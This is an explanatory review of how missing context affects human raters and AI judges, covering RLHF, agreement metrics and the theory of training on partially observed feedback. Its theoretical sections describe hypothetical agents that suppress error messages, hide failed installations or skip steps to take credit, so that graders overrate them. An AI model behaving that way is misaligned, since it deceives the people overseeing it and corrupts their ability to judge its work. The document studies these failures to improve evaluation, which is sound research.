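# Missing context and the reliability of human raters and AI judges

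## What graders see and how their reliability is measured

Companies and researchers who build AI systems need to score far more outputs than experts could read, so they rely on graders. A grader may be a person (a rater), a language model prompted or fine-tuned to assess another model's work (an AI judge), or a reward model, which gives each output a number that training tries to raise. These scores are used in published comparisons between models and in training new ones. Often the grader sees only part of what it would need to score an output correctly, such as the answer without the document it was based on, or the request without the rules the system had to follow. Researchers study what errors result from this missing context, whether people and machines make the same ones, and how many disappear once the grader has the full context.

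A grader without the source material can miss an error that the source would reveal. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses from six language models that had to work from supplied material. For questions, the material was three passages from a search. Annotators with the same passages marked every stretch of text that contradicted the passages or went beyond them. One user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the model replied that the cost could not be determined from the passages. The annotators marked this as contradicting the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) later gave the reply to an AI judge in an experiment on hiding the source. Given the reply alone, the judge found no error in any of three runs. Given the passages as well, it flagged the reply and cited the first passage,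 which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, potentially rising to $400 or $500.

The reply alone does not reveal the mistake. A careful system should decline to guess when its passages do not give the price, so the same reply would have been correct if the price had been missing. A judge that sees only the reply cannot tell the two situations apart, and any verdict it gives will be wrong in one of them. General knowledge can only help it guess which situation is more likely.

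The source is the material that an output has to respect, which here is the three passages. Full context is everything needed to tell a correct output from an incorrect one in a given case. Partial evidence is any part of the full context that makes some cases look the same even though their correct verdicts differ. A blind judge grades without the source, and an informed judge is the same judge grading with it.

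### From a comparison to a training signal

Graders matter most where a model learns from them, and the best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Next, raters read prompts with two completions each and pick the better one, and developers train a reward model on many such picks. Finally, the language model writes new completions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely.

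The second step usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for completion y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two completions have equal scores, the predicted probability that the rater prefers either one is 0.5, and a two-point lead raises it to about 0.88 for the higher-scoring completion. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which widens the gap in favour of the completion the rater chose. The formula includes the prompt, the two completions and the choice, but not what the rater could see while choosing.

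Suppose a rater without the passages compares the second-floor reply with one that quotes $100 to $300 per square foot. The figure may look invented and the refusal honest. If the rater picks the refusal, the reward model learns to score it above the correct price, and the last step makes such refusals more common. A rater with the passages would push training in the opposite direction. Even then, the reward model can fail to learn the preference, because its input is only a prompt and a completion. Unless developers put the passages in the prompt, it has to predict an informed rater's choice from partial evidence.

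Lambert treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the stages that come after a model has learned to predict text. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method in which a program, rather than a grader, checks the answer to a mathematics problem or a similar task. Graders still assess answers that no program can check, but an AI judge can now do much of this work, supplying either the comparisons or the scores.

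### What a grader may or may not see

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI judge by its input and output. The input is the item to assess, combined with some context, which is often just the prompt template and sometimes includes the dialogue history. The output can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two items or a selection from several. One template reprinted in the survey has a slot for an article, and the judge must decide whether the article supports a given sentence. Judges whose templates have no such slot still return verdicts.

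The table lists what a grader may have or lack and, for each item, gives an example of a fault the grader could miss without it. Most of the examples are invented.

| Material | A fault that can stay hidden without it |
|---|---|
| The user's request | A well-written answer to some other question |
| The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | A promised refund that company policy forbids |
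| Earlier turns of the conversation | A recipe with peanuts for a user who had mentioned an allergy |
| Source documents | A reply that the passages give no price, when one does |
| Tool calls and their results | A report that all tests passed, from an agent that never ran them |
| A reference answer | A wrong total in a calculation that the grader cannot redo |
| The model's reasoning | A correct answer that the model reached by guessing |

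Judges see different material depending on the task. According to Kumar and colleagues, general-purpose judges see the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a scoring guide or a reference answer, while judges that check summaries or search-based answers also see the documents. Standard templates have no place for the system prompt, the policy or the tools that the system called. Benchmarks for agents, which are systems that act over many steps, mostly score the outcome rather than the steps.

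Unlike the other items in the table, a reference answer is an answer known to be acceptable, so the grader can compare the model's answer with it. However, it may omit most of what the source contains. It is also often privileged information, meaning material that the grader has but the graded model did not.

The source depends on the task. For a translation it is the original sentence, for a summary it is the article, and for a request such as exactly three paragraphs in lower case it is the instruction itself. The full context also includes the rules for what counts as an error. Niu and colleagues had annotators mark claims that the passages did not support, even if the claims might be true, such as the name of a local officer. A rater who knew the officer but not this rule would have accepted the sentence and been wrong by the corpus's standard.

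### Three ways for evidence to fail

A grader may never see the evidence. A teacher who marks a book report without having read the book can judge the spelling and the argument, but will miss that the report names the wrong murderer. The blind judge of the second-floor reply had the same problem.

A grader can also have the evidence and fail to use it. An accountant might receive a full box of receipts but read only the summary sheet on top before signing. The receipts were enough to catch the error, so sending a second copy would not help. An AI judge fails in this way if it is given a passage that states the price and still passes the refusal.

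Lastly, the material can be incomplete or misleading. A surveyor who works carefully from a floor plan that predates the last renovation might report a wall that is no longer there. Reading the plan more closely would not prevent this mistake, because it comes from trusting the plan. An AI judge would face the same problem if it were given passages with the price cut out, or passages that belong to another question.

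A judge can reach a wrong verdict because it lacked the source, failed to use evidence it had, or was given a faulty file. Counting wrong verdicts cannot distinguish these causes, but comparing conditions can. If a judge fails without the source and succeeds with it, it needed the source, and the remedy is to supply it. If it fails even with the source, a careful expert can try the same file. If the expert gets the case right, the evidence was there and the judge did not use it, so the remedy is a better judge or a shorter file. If the expert makes the same mistake, the file itself is suspect, and the remedy is to check where its material came from.

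### Agreement is not accuracy

Studies of graders commonly report agreement, which is how often two raters give the same verdict or how often an AI judge matches a human label. Accuracy is how often the verdict is correct. Two raters who both lack the passages would probably both pass the second-floor reply. They would agree perfectly but both be wrong, because they are missing the same fact.

Adding more graders does not fix errors caused by missing context. A vote cancels errors only to the extent that the graders' errors are independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures the correlation between judges' errors separately from the validity of their judgments. Ten judges who lack the same passage tend to make the same errors, so their vote is closer in reliability to one judge's verdict than to a vote of ten independent judges.

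High agreement among human raters is still useful. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' scores had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.967, and no pair fell below 0.939. The paper infers that when an AI judge's scores differ substantially from theirs, variation among the annotators is unlikely to be the main reason. That inference is sound, but the correlations measure only how closely the annotators agreed, and they would look the same if all nine had lacked the same document.

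An agreement figure also depends on whom the judge has to agree with. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge whose verdicts reached 0.83 agreement with at least one expert, while the same verdicts reached only 0.51 with the majority of experts.

A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that its judgments are good, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured both repeatability and position bias for 16 of them. It measured repeatability by running each judge several times on the same pairs of answers, and position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Two of these judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 on repeatability, but their rates of choosing the first answer were 19 and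 12.5 percentage points away from an even split.

### The measures

Raw agreement flatters graders when one label is common. Take 100 answers and two raters who each flag ten of them. They flag two in common and pass 82 in common, so they agree on 84%. But two raters flagging ten each at random would already agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce:

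κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label. Here κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance gives. The same pattern turns up in practice. Three AI evaluators with identical prompts, in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), averaged a kappa of 0.118, although on one heavily lopsided category their percentage agreement was high.

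Norman and colleagues report that on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons with expert preferences, a judge with about 85% raw agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If both figures described the same items, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71, but three labels (first, second, tie) used equally often would give only 0.33. Their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people had called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Raw agreement can still mislead, because a reader who sees only "85% agreement" does not learn how the judge handled the ties.

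Their results also show that matching preferences can be very different from being correct. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B have nearly equal kappas of 0.489 and 0.465. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, they score 0.875 and 0.283.

Correlation, another common measure, ignores a constant offset, so a judge that always scores one point below the raters correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation as a first screen and kappa as a second. Its human baseline is a kappa of 0.801, which means people did not agree perfectly even when they all compared responses with the same ground-truth answer.

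When each item has a known correct label, balanced accuracy measures how well the judge matches those labels. It is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of correct items it doesn't flag. For example, a hypothetical judge that flags 90% of faulty answers and 70% of correct ones leaves 30% of the correct answers unflagged. Its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, even though its recall, the share of faulty items it flags, is 0.90.

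The averaging matters because the proportion of faulty items varies widely between tasks. In Niu and colleagues' corpus, 68.6% of the short business descriptions contained a marked error, compared with 27.6% of the summaries of recent news. A judge that flagged everything would be right 69% of the time on the first task and 28% on the second, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 on both.

Precision, the share of complaints that point at a real fault, measures how trustworthy a single complaint is, which balanced accuracy does not show. It depends on the proportion of answers that are faulty. If the constructed judge grades 1,000 answers, 100 of them faulty, it flags 90 of the faulty answers and 630 of the 900 correct ones, so seven in eight of its complaints are false alarms, or complaints about correct answers. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were faulty, the same judge would be right in 450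 of its 800 complaints, or 56%.

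## Theory of training on feedback from a grader who sees only part

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a rater's choice from the two completions and has no term for what the rater could see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, added that term and worked out what a model then learns from the choices. In their examples, a software assistant runs commands on a computer and the rater reads only the log, but the mathematics applies to any system whose raters see an incomplete record of its work.

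### From the run to the record

Let s be the sequence of states that the environment passes through in one complete run. Each state earns a reward, and the return G(s) is the sum of these rewards over the run, where later rewards may count for less. G(s) measures how good the run really was by the rater's own standards. A policy π is the rule the trained system uses to pick its actions, and its true value J(π) is the average return over the runs it produces.

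A rater who saw everything would choose between two runs with probability

P(s beats s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))),

where β sets how reliably the rater picks the better run. Researchers call such a rater Boltzmann-rational, meaning that mistakes happen but become rarer as the gap in return widens. Because σ is invertible, unlimited choices would reveal the difference in return between any two runs, and so the whole of G up to an added constant. The constant does not affect which policy is best. Comparisons by a rater who sees everything therefore contain all that training needs.

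Lang and colleagues put two steps between the run and the choice. An observation function O turns the run into a record o = O(s), such as a log file. The rater reads the record and forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability the rater gives to each possible run after seeing o. The belief can be any probability distribution and need not be accurate. The rater then values the record at the expected return under that belief,

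V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all runs s,

and picks o over o′ with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))).

The standard training algorithm has no input for the record. It fits the choices as though the rater had compared the runs themselves, so the return it infers for a run is the value the rater gave to that run's record:

G_obs(s) = V(O(s)).

Two runs that leave the same record get the same G_obs, however much their true returns differ. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy π with the highest average G_obs, or J_obs(π) in the paper's notation, so training raises J only to the extent that J agrees with J_obs.

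This derivation assumes that a given run always leaves the same record. If records varied at random, the algorithm would receive choice frequencies averaged over several possible records. Because σ is nonlinear, that average generally differs from the frequency σ gives for the average values. Lang and colleagues also extend the derivation to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

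### A failed installation with a clean log

A hypothetical example shows how J_obs and J can differ. An agent installs a program, and the rater reads only the log. A successful installation leaves a clean log and is worth 4. A failure with a visible error is worth 0. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves a clean log too. The rater dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −1.

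Suppose that a clean log makes the rater believe in success with probability p. The rater then values the clean log at

4p − 1(1 − p) = 5p − 1.

A visible failure gets 0, so the rater prefers a hidden failure whenever 5p − 1 > 0, or p > 0.2. At p = 0.6, the rater values a clean log at 2. That is 3 too high for a hidden failure, which is actually worth −1, and 2 too low for a real success, because the rater cannot rule out a hidden failure.

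Lang and colleagues name these two gaps the overestimation error and the underestimation error of a run:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Averaging the errors over the runs that a policy produces gives its overestimation error E⁺(π) and its underestimation error E⁻(π). If the installation succeeds half the time and p = 0.6, an honest agent, which leaves errors visible, has a true value of 2 and a J_obs of 1. An agent that suppresses errors has a true value of 1.5 and a J_obs of 2. The average overestimation error is 0 for the honest agent and 1.5 for the suppressing agent, and the average underestimation error is 1 for both. Training would select the suppressing agent, although the rater would prefer the honest one if fully informed.

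### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The paper defines two faults, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference's. The error-suppressing agent fits this definition. Lang and colleagues call the inflation deceptive because the policy systematically produces false beliefs and gains from them. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

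A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true value. It corrects a doubt in the rater's mind but gives up more value than the rater would have wanted. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could summarise the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour going through the past week in detail. The adviser is better informed as a result, but the meeting is less useful.

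Theorem 4.5 links these faults to training. It assumes that each state produces a fixed observation, and it compares a policy π* that maximizes true value but not J_obs with a policy π_obs that maximizes J_obs but not true value. Relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reason is short. For every run, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over runs gives

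J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Compared with π*, the policy π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the difference between its overestimation error E⁺ and its underestimation error E⁻, E⁺ − E⁻, must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which together with the lower J is overjustification.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A policy's evaluation error is J_obs − J. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds that of the true optimum by at least the true return it loses. In the installation case at p = 0.6, suppressing errors lowers the true return by 0.5 and raises the evaluation error by 1.5, from −1 to 0.5.

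The theorem gives the direction of the fault but not its size, and it does not apply when the best policy also looks best to the grader. Misjudged runs alone do not show that a policy is bad, since Lang and colleagues construct cases in which graders overestimate the optimal policy and others in which they underestimate a suboptimal one. The incentive extends even to outcomes the policy does not control. In another example, the learned policy hides the bad ones and gives up reward to reveal the good ones.

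### Why a more suspicious rater does not solve it

Training raters to distrust clean logs could discourage the agent from suppressing errors. In the installation case, the agent would gain nothing from suppression if the rater's p were below 0.2. Now suppose the agent has a third option, to leave errors visible and print a long report after each success. The report proves the success but is a nuisance to read, so a reported success is worth 3. The table gives the values when installation succeeds half the time.

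| Policy | True value J | J_obs at p = 0.4 | J_obs at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors visible, silent on success | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors suppressed | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Errors visible, long report on success | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting rater rewards suppression, while the more doubtful one rewards the unwanted report, which is overjustification. No value of p makes the best policy score highest, because it beats suppression only if p is below 0.2 and beats the report only if p is above 0.8.

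Lang and colleagues' examples behave similarly. In one, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation always appears in the log, so if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either skipped the installation or failed and hid the error. Let r be the extra penalty that the rater attaches to hiding. When the attempt is worth making, training selects the error-hiding policy if the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure, given a log that doesn't mention CUDA, is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is about 0.83. A rater who thought a hidden failure 80% likely would therefore still reward concealment, because the remaining chance that the agent did nothing makes silence look better than an open failure.

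When CUDA is too unlikely to install to be worth attempting, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. Standard training never produces this policy if the attempt has any chance of success, because an attempt with errors hidden leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a better one if it succeeds. If the rater's suspicion is above the threshold, the learned policy still attempts the installation, but with errors visible. The attempt will probably fail, but showing the errors avoids a log with no CUDA output, which the rater would take as a sign of hidden errors.

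In their other example, silence can instead be a sign of success. The agent installs the programming language Python and then its NumPy library, which by default produces no output when it installs successfully. If the installation has an even chance of succeeding and verbose logging carries a penalty of 1, the agent's behavior changes at a trust level of 0.3. When the rater thinks silence has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, the agent learns to skip the NumPy installation and take the credit. Below that level, it learns to produce logs that nobody wants.

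Experiments checked these thresholds by training reward functions on a simulated rater's choices, varying the rater's belief and the size of the penalty, and recording which policy came out best. The results matched the theory in every case in the CUDA example and in all but four cases in the NumPy example. This confirms the calculations for environments with about seven states. Testing whether trained language models behave the same way requires experiments that revise or train a model on actual judgments.

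### If the rater knows the policy

The problem disappears in the special case where the rater knows exactly which policy produced the runs and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs then equals J. Such a rater would not need to look at the log, since they could work out the policy's average return from what they already know.

In the first installation case, a rater who knows that the agent suppresses errors and succeeds half the time would give a clean log a 50% chance of meaning success. With p = 0.5, the rater values the log at 1.5, which is the policy's true average. For the honest agent, a clean log always means success, so p = 1 and J_obs is 2, again the true value. The rater therefore ranks the two policies correctly but still misrates every individual run of the error-suppressing agent, giving each hidden failure 1.5 when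 it is worth −1.

The paper calls this case unrealistic, and the example suggests one reason it would be hard to get close to. A rater who has only worked with the honest agent correctly learns that clean logs mean success and values them at 4. If developers then fit a fixed reward model to those judgments and continue training the agent, suppression gets a J_obs of 4, while honesty gets 2. The rater's belief was accurate for the policy that produced the comparisons but became wrong once training changed the policy.

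### What a learner can recover from known beliefs

Standard training goes wrong partly because it assumes the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a better algorithm could infer if it knew the belief B and the records. They call a return function feedback-compatible if it gives the same choice probabilities as the true one for every pair of records. No amount of comparison data can distinguish between feedback-compatible functions.

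Theorem 5.2 describes all of them. A return function G̃ is feedback-compatible exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. First, G′ averages to zero under the rater's belief for every record, so that adding it leaves all the values V(o) unchanged. In linear algebra, G′ lies in the kernel of the belief matrix. It must also be a return that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The paper calls the set of such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return function up to a constant and so determine the best policy.

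In the installation case with only the first two policies, the ambiguity is not zero. From the rater's choices at p = 0.6, a learner can infer that a clean log has value 2 relative to a visible failure. That value fits a success worth 4 and a hidden failure worth −1, since 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2, but it also fits a success worth 0 and a hidden failure worth 5. Even a learner that knew the rater's belief perfectly could infer the second pair and conclude that the rater wants failures hidden.

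The CUDA example has the same kind of ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without error suppression, so the rater's choices determine only a weighted average of the values of these two outcomes. Some reward functions consistent with the feedback therefore assign arbitrarily high reward to success with suppression. In the NumPy example, two runs still share a log, but the ambiguity vanishes because the states in those runs also occur in other runs that the rater can identify, which is enough to determine the missing value.

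Missing information is a different problem from noise. If several runs always leave the same record, the belief matrix necessarily loses information, and only the structure of the rewards can restore it. If each record is instead a noisy version of the run, a learner can recover the return function even without knowing which record the rater saw, provided that the noise can be inverted with linear algebra and the rater is a Bayesian who gives every run a nonzero prior probability.

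Nobody would know a real rater's belief exactly, and Theorem 5.4 deals with small mistakes about it. If the ambiguity is zero and the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most a sufficiently small ρ, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q(X, Y), with Q(X, Y) = XY(12XY² + 1).

Y is the size of the belief matrix, restricted to returns that rewards can produce. X measures how hard that matrix is to invert, and it is large when two quite different return functions lead to nearly the same values. The error in the inferred return shrinks in proportion to ρ, and the shortfall of the resulting policy shrinks with it. But if X is large, the bound may be too loose to be useful even when the belief is only slightly wrong.

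As a proof of concept, the authors compared standard learning with a version that was given the simulated rater's belief. They trained each reward function by logistic regression on 28 pairs of runs and their exact choice probabilities, then computed the best policy for it. Across four settings, two from each example, standard learning never found the truly best policy, while the belief-aware version found it in three. In the fourth setting, with CUDA, both versions learned to hide errors, which the remaining ambiguity allows.

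The CUDA example, one of the three successes, also left some ambiguity, and the authors attribute its success to luck. Only the two NumPy results therefore support the theory's positive prediction. Knowing the belief could even do harm when ambiguity remains. In one case in the paper, some return functions compatible with the feedback lead to worse policies than J_obs does.

### What a grader must be able to tell apart

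Lang and colleagues ask what one can learn from choices made on a given record. A prior matter is what the record has to contain. Kumar and colleagues state a condition for this, which they adapt from a 1970 theorem in cybernetics by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. Let w be the source and any other circumstances that the output had to respect, let y be an output, and let a(y, w) be the correct verdict on y in those circumstances. Write h(w) for what remains of w in the material the grader receives. The material is sufficient if

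h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every output y.

Any two situations that look alike to the grader must deserve the same verdict, whatever the output says. The grader can therefore do without a great deal of detail, namely anything that never changes a verdict. But the condition is demanding because it has to hold for every output. A judge of the second-floor reply doesn't need to know the date on which a passage appeared, but it would if a reply misquoted the date. Training makes this requirement matter more, because it moves the model towards outputs that score well, including ones that nobody had in mind when choosing the judge's inputs.

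Information theory gives the same limit in a general form, the data-processing inequality. Let A be the correct verdict, X what the judge sees and V the verdict it gives. If V depends on A only through X, then

I(A; V) ≤ I(A; X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. No processing of X can add information about A that X lacks. A larger model, a longer chain of reasoning and a random element all count as processing.

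Suppose two situations look identical to the judge but deserve opposite verdicts. Because the judge can't tell them apart, it flags the output with the same probability f in both. It therefore catches the faulty output with probability f and leaves the correct one alone with probability 1 − f, so its balanced accuracy is (f + 1 − f)/2 = 0.5 for any f.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge limits on what the theory supports. The cybernetic theorem concerns making outcomes predictable, which is not the same as making them good, and they do not estimate mutual information in their experiments. The sufficiency condition does not depend on the theorem, because it follows from the fact that one input cannot receive two different correct verdicts.

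*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) applies a related idea to the records AI agents leave behind. A yes-or-no question of fact can be answered from a record if some procedure can recover the true answer from it in every case within scope. Under Janssen's evidentiary-adequacy criterion, this is possible only if the record classifies events in the categories the question uses (such as protected data or an external channel) and includes the relation the answer depends on (such as whether one item derives from another or whether an authorisation was still valid).

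In Janssen's main example, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The log records that each action took place and was permitted, but not whether anything in the message came from the documents. No one can tell from the log, even with more entries of the same kind, whether the barrier between the two agents held.

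Janssen claims only that the two features are necessary. A record with both can still mislead if it is incomplete or falsely labelled. The criterion also doesn't cover properties of many cases taken together, such as fairness. The argument for it assumes logs that lack the two features, so it doesn't show how often real logs lack them. Janssen proposes a test with three panels of experts. The first would get the bare log, the second the log with a graph of where information came from, and the third the fully classified record. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial for that setting. Janssen's report gives the protocol but no results.

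### How much rests on the assumptions

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not Boltzmann-rational. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Theorem 4.5 uses the assumption only to establish what training maximises, and its argument would be unchanged under any other model of human choice that led training to assign each record a fixed value. Theorem 5.2 depends on the assumption much more, because a learner has to work backwards from choice frequencies to values. Their proposed algorithm also requires the value of β.

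The assumption of known beliefs is harder to defend. Beliefs differ between people, and nobody who reads a long log assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these sequences with features, which are broader properties such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The true return weights each feature by how strongly it is present, while the rater's feedback weights it by how strongly the rater believes it is present. A broader model can then replace the true belief model if it can represent every return and feedback function that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own.

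Lang and Forré make a preliminary, untested proposal to build such models from the internal representations of large AI models. Li and colleagues object that belief models with states specified by hand do not transfer to agents that work in free-form language. This objection applies fully to the original remedy but less to Lang and Forré's version, which tries to avoid specifying the features by hand. Only an experiment could show whether it succeeds.

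The model also assumes one rater with a fixed reward, which Lang and colleagues justify by pointing to raters who follow a written specification. Without a specification, two raters might disagree because they want different things, and more evidence would not settle the disagreement. *RLHS* (2025) adds that the model counts only value within the interaction itself. A user who is happy with an answer may act on it and later regret the result, even if the user saw everything there was to see at the time.

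Two further simplifications concern communication. The first is that the rater in RLHF can only pick one of two options. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a setting in which a person and an AI system both act to satisfy the person's preferences, which only the person knows. In one of its examples, the best joint solution has the system reveal error messages. The incentive to hide them therefore comes from RLHF, not from partial observation alone. The second is that Lang and colleagues leave out systems that report on their own success, such as an asset manager that assures a client of gains it has not made. This is a large omission for language models, because much of what a grader reads is text the model wrote.

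### What carries over to an AI judge

The sufficiency condition and the data-processing inequality apply directly to AI judges, and Kumar and colleagues use them that way. Lang and colleagues write about human raters, so extending their theorem to AI judges is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the proof doesn't depend on the rater being human. If developers train a model on a judge's scores, the average score replaces J_obs. Training is designed to raise that average, so no assumption about Boltzmann-rational choice is needed. But the score must be on the same scale as the true value for the overestimation and underestimation errors to have a clear meaning.

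By the same reasoning, showing the judge everything that bears on the verdict makes correct scores possible but does not guarantee them. Lang and Forré allow for a rater who observes the complete run and still misjudges its features, such as a reader who has an entire mathematical proof and cannot tell whether it is correct. The resulting feedback has the same mathematical form as feedback from a rater who saw only part of the run. By inference, an AI judge creates the same incentive whether it overlooks a decisive passage or never receives it. A judge that trusts a doctored record also creates this incentive, because its score reflects a run that did not take place.

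Li and colleagues give a theoretical result about a grader who sees the complete record. In their model, a monitor reads everything the agent did and reports either a deception or no deception. A verifier awards the monitor +c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else. The agent loses an amount proportional to the monitor's award. Every equilibrium of the game is honest if the verifier is perfect, an honest optimal policy exists, and the expected penalty for every dishonest policy exceeds what that policy gains from evaluation error.

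The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if the verifier's expected scores are always off by less than c/2 and the penalties satisfy a stricter condition. The smallest gap between a right and a wrong report is c, so errors of c/2 or more on both sides could close it. Even when the whole record is available, the guarantee therefore depends on how accurately someone checks the complaints.

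One remedy may be easier to apply to AI judges than to human raters. A developer can show the same judge thousands of records, with and without the missing evidence, and measure how its scores change. This would show which situations the judge fails to distinguish, though it would not reveal a belief in Lang and colleagues' sense. Repeating the measurement during training would also show whether the model being trained had begun to produce more of those situations. Human raters could not supply comparisons on that scale, and they would remember the evidence once they had seen it.

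## Experiments on human raters given less or more context

Raters remember evidence they have seen, so experimenters either show each person some items with context and others without it, or show the two versions of each item to different people. The best-known results come from translation, where researchers disagreed about whether a machine had matched professional translators. The answer depended partly on how much of each text the raters saw.

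### Translations judged by the sentence and by the article

In 2018 researchers at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences in random order, and their scores for human and machine translations did not differ significantly. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed the same translations to raters who also read whole articles.

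Their raters were professional translators with at least three years' experience. For each text, a rater compared a human and a machine translation and picked the better one or declared a tie. Four raters saw the Chinese original and judged adequacy, meaning which translation expressed it better. Another four judged fluency, meaning which translation was better English, without seeing the original. All of them judged both isolated sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. The table gives the number of judgments of each kind, with Cohen's kappa for agreement between raters.

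| Judgment | Human better | Machine better | Tie | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | 86 | 103 | 19 | 0.14 |
| Adequacy, articles | 104 | 74 | 22 | 0.13 |
| Fluency, sentences | 106 | 66 | 36 | 0.13 |
| Fluency, articles | 99 | 44 | 57 | 0.32 |

The analysis used a sign test, which drops ties and checks whether the remaining choices could plausibly have come from tossing a fair coin. On adequacy, raters preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 choices between sentences, which is not a significant preference either way (p = 0.244). When comparing whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178 choices, which is significant at the 5% level. On fluency, their preference for the human translation was statistically significant in both settings.

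One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used three different names: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only the sentence with "WeChat Move" would find the name plausible, and would need to read other sentences to notice the inconsistency. A bilingual rater could tell that "Twitter Move Car" is wrong from the Chinese sentence alone, which shows that the app belongs to WeChat.

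A later article by two of the same researchers and others, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), gives a clearer example. It quotes a machine translation that says "his family" when referring to the family of the Olympic shooter Zhang Binbin, who is a woman. The Chinese sentence doesn't indicate her gender, so it isn't enough on its own to show whether "his" is correct.

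### How much of the shift comes from context

A significant result for articles and a non-significant one for sentences do not by themselves show that the two differ. Comparing the shares directly (58.4% for articles and 45.5% for sentences) gives a p-value of about 0.01, but this calculation treats all choices as independent, although several raters judged the same texts. The sentence figure also comes from only two raters, because the sentence judgments of the other two adequacy raters were discarded after their sentences were found to overlap with articles they had read in full. The remaining two shifted in the same direction as the whole group, from 86 of 189 on sentences to 49 of 85 on articles.

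Agreement was low throughout. On adequacy, two raters gave the same label only about half the time. Läubli and colleagues point to the high quality of the machine translations and to the lack of guidelines on how serious each kind of error was. Carelessness is an unlikely reason, because when the researchers deliberately scrambled most of one translation, raters rejected it in all but 1 of 40 articles and 5 of 128 sentences. Raters also used ties differently. One adequacy rater never declared a tie on an article, while another did so for 15 of 50.

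Showing the adequacy raters whole articles changed their overall preference but left their kappa almost unchanged, so an experiment that measured only agreement would have missed the effect. The preference does not measure accuracy either, because the professional translation was assumed to be better.

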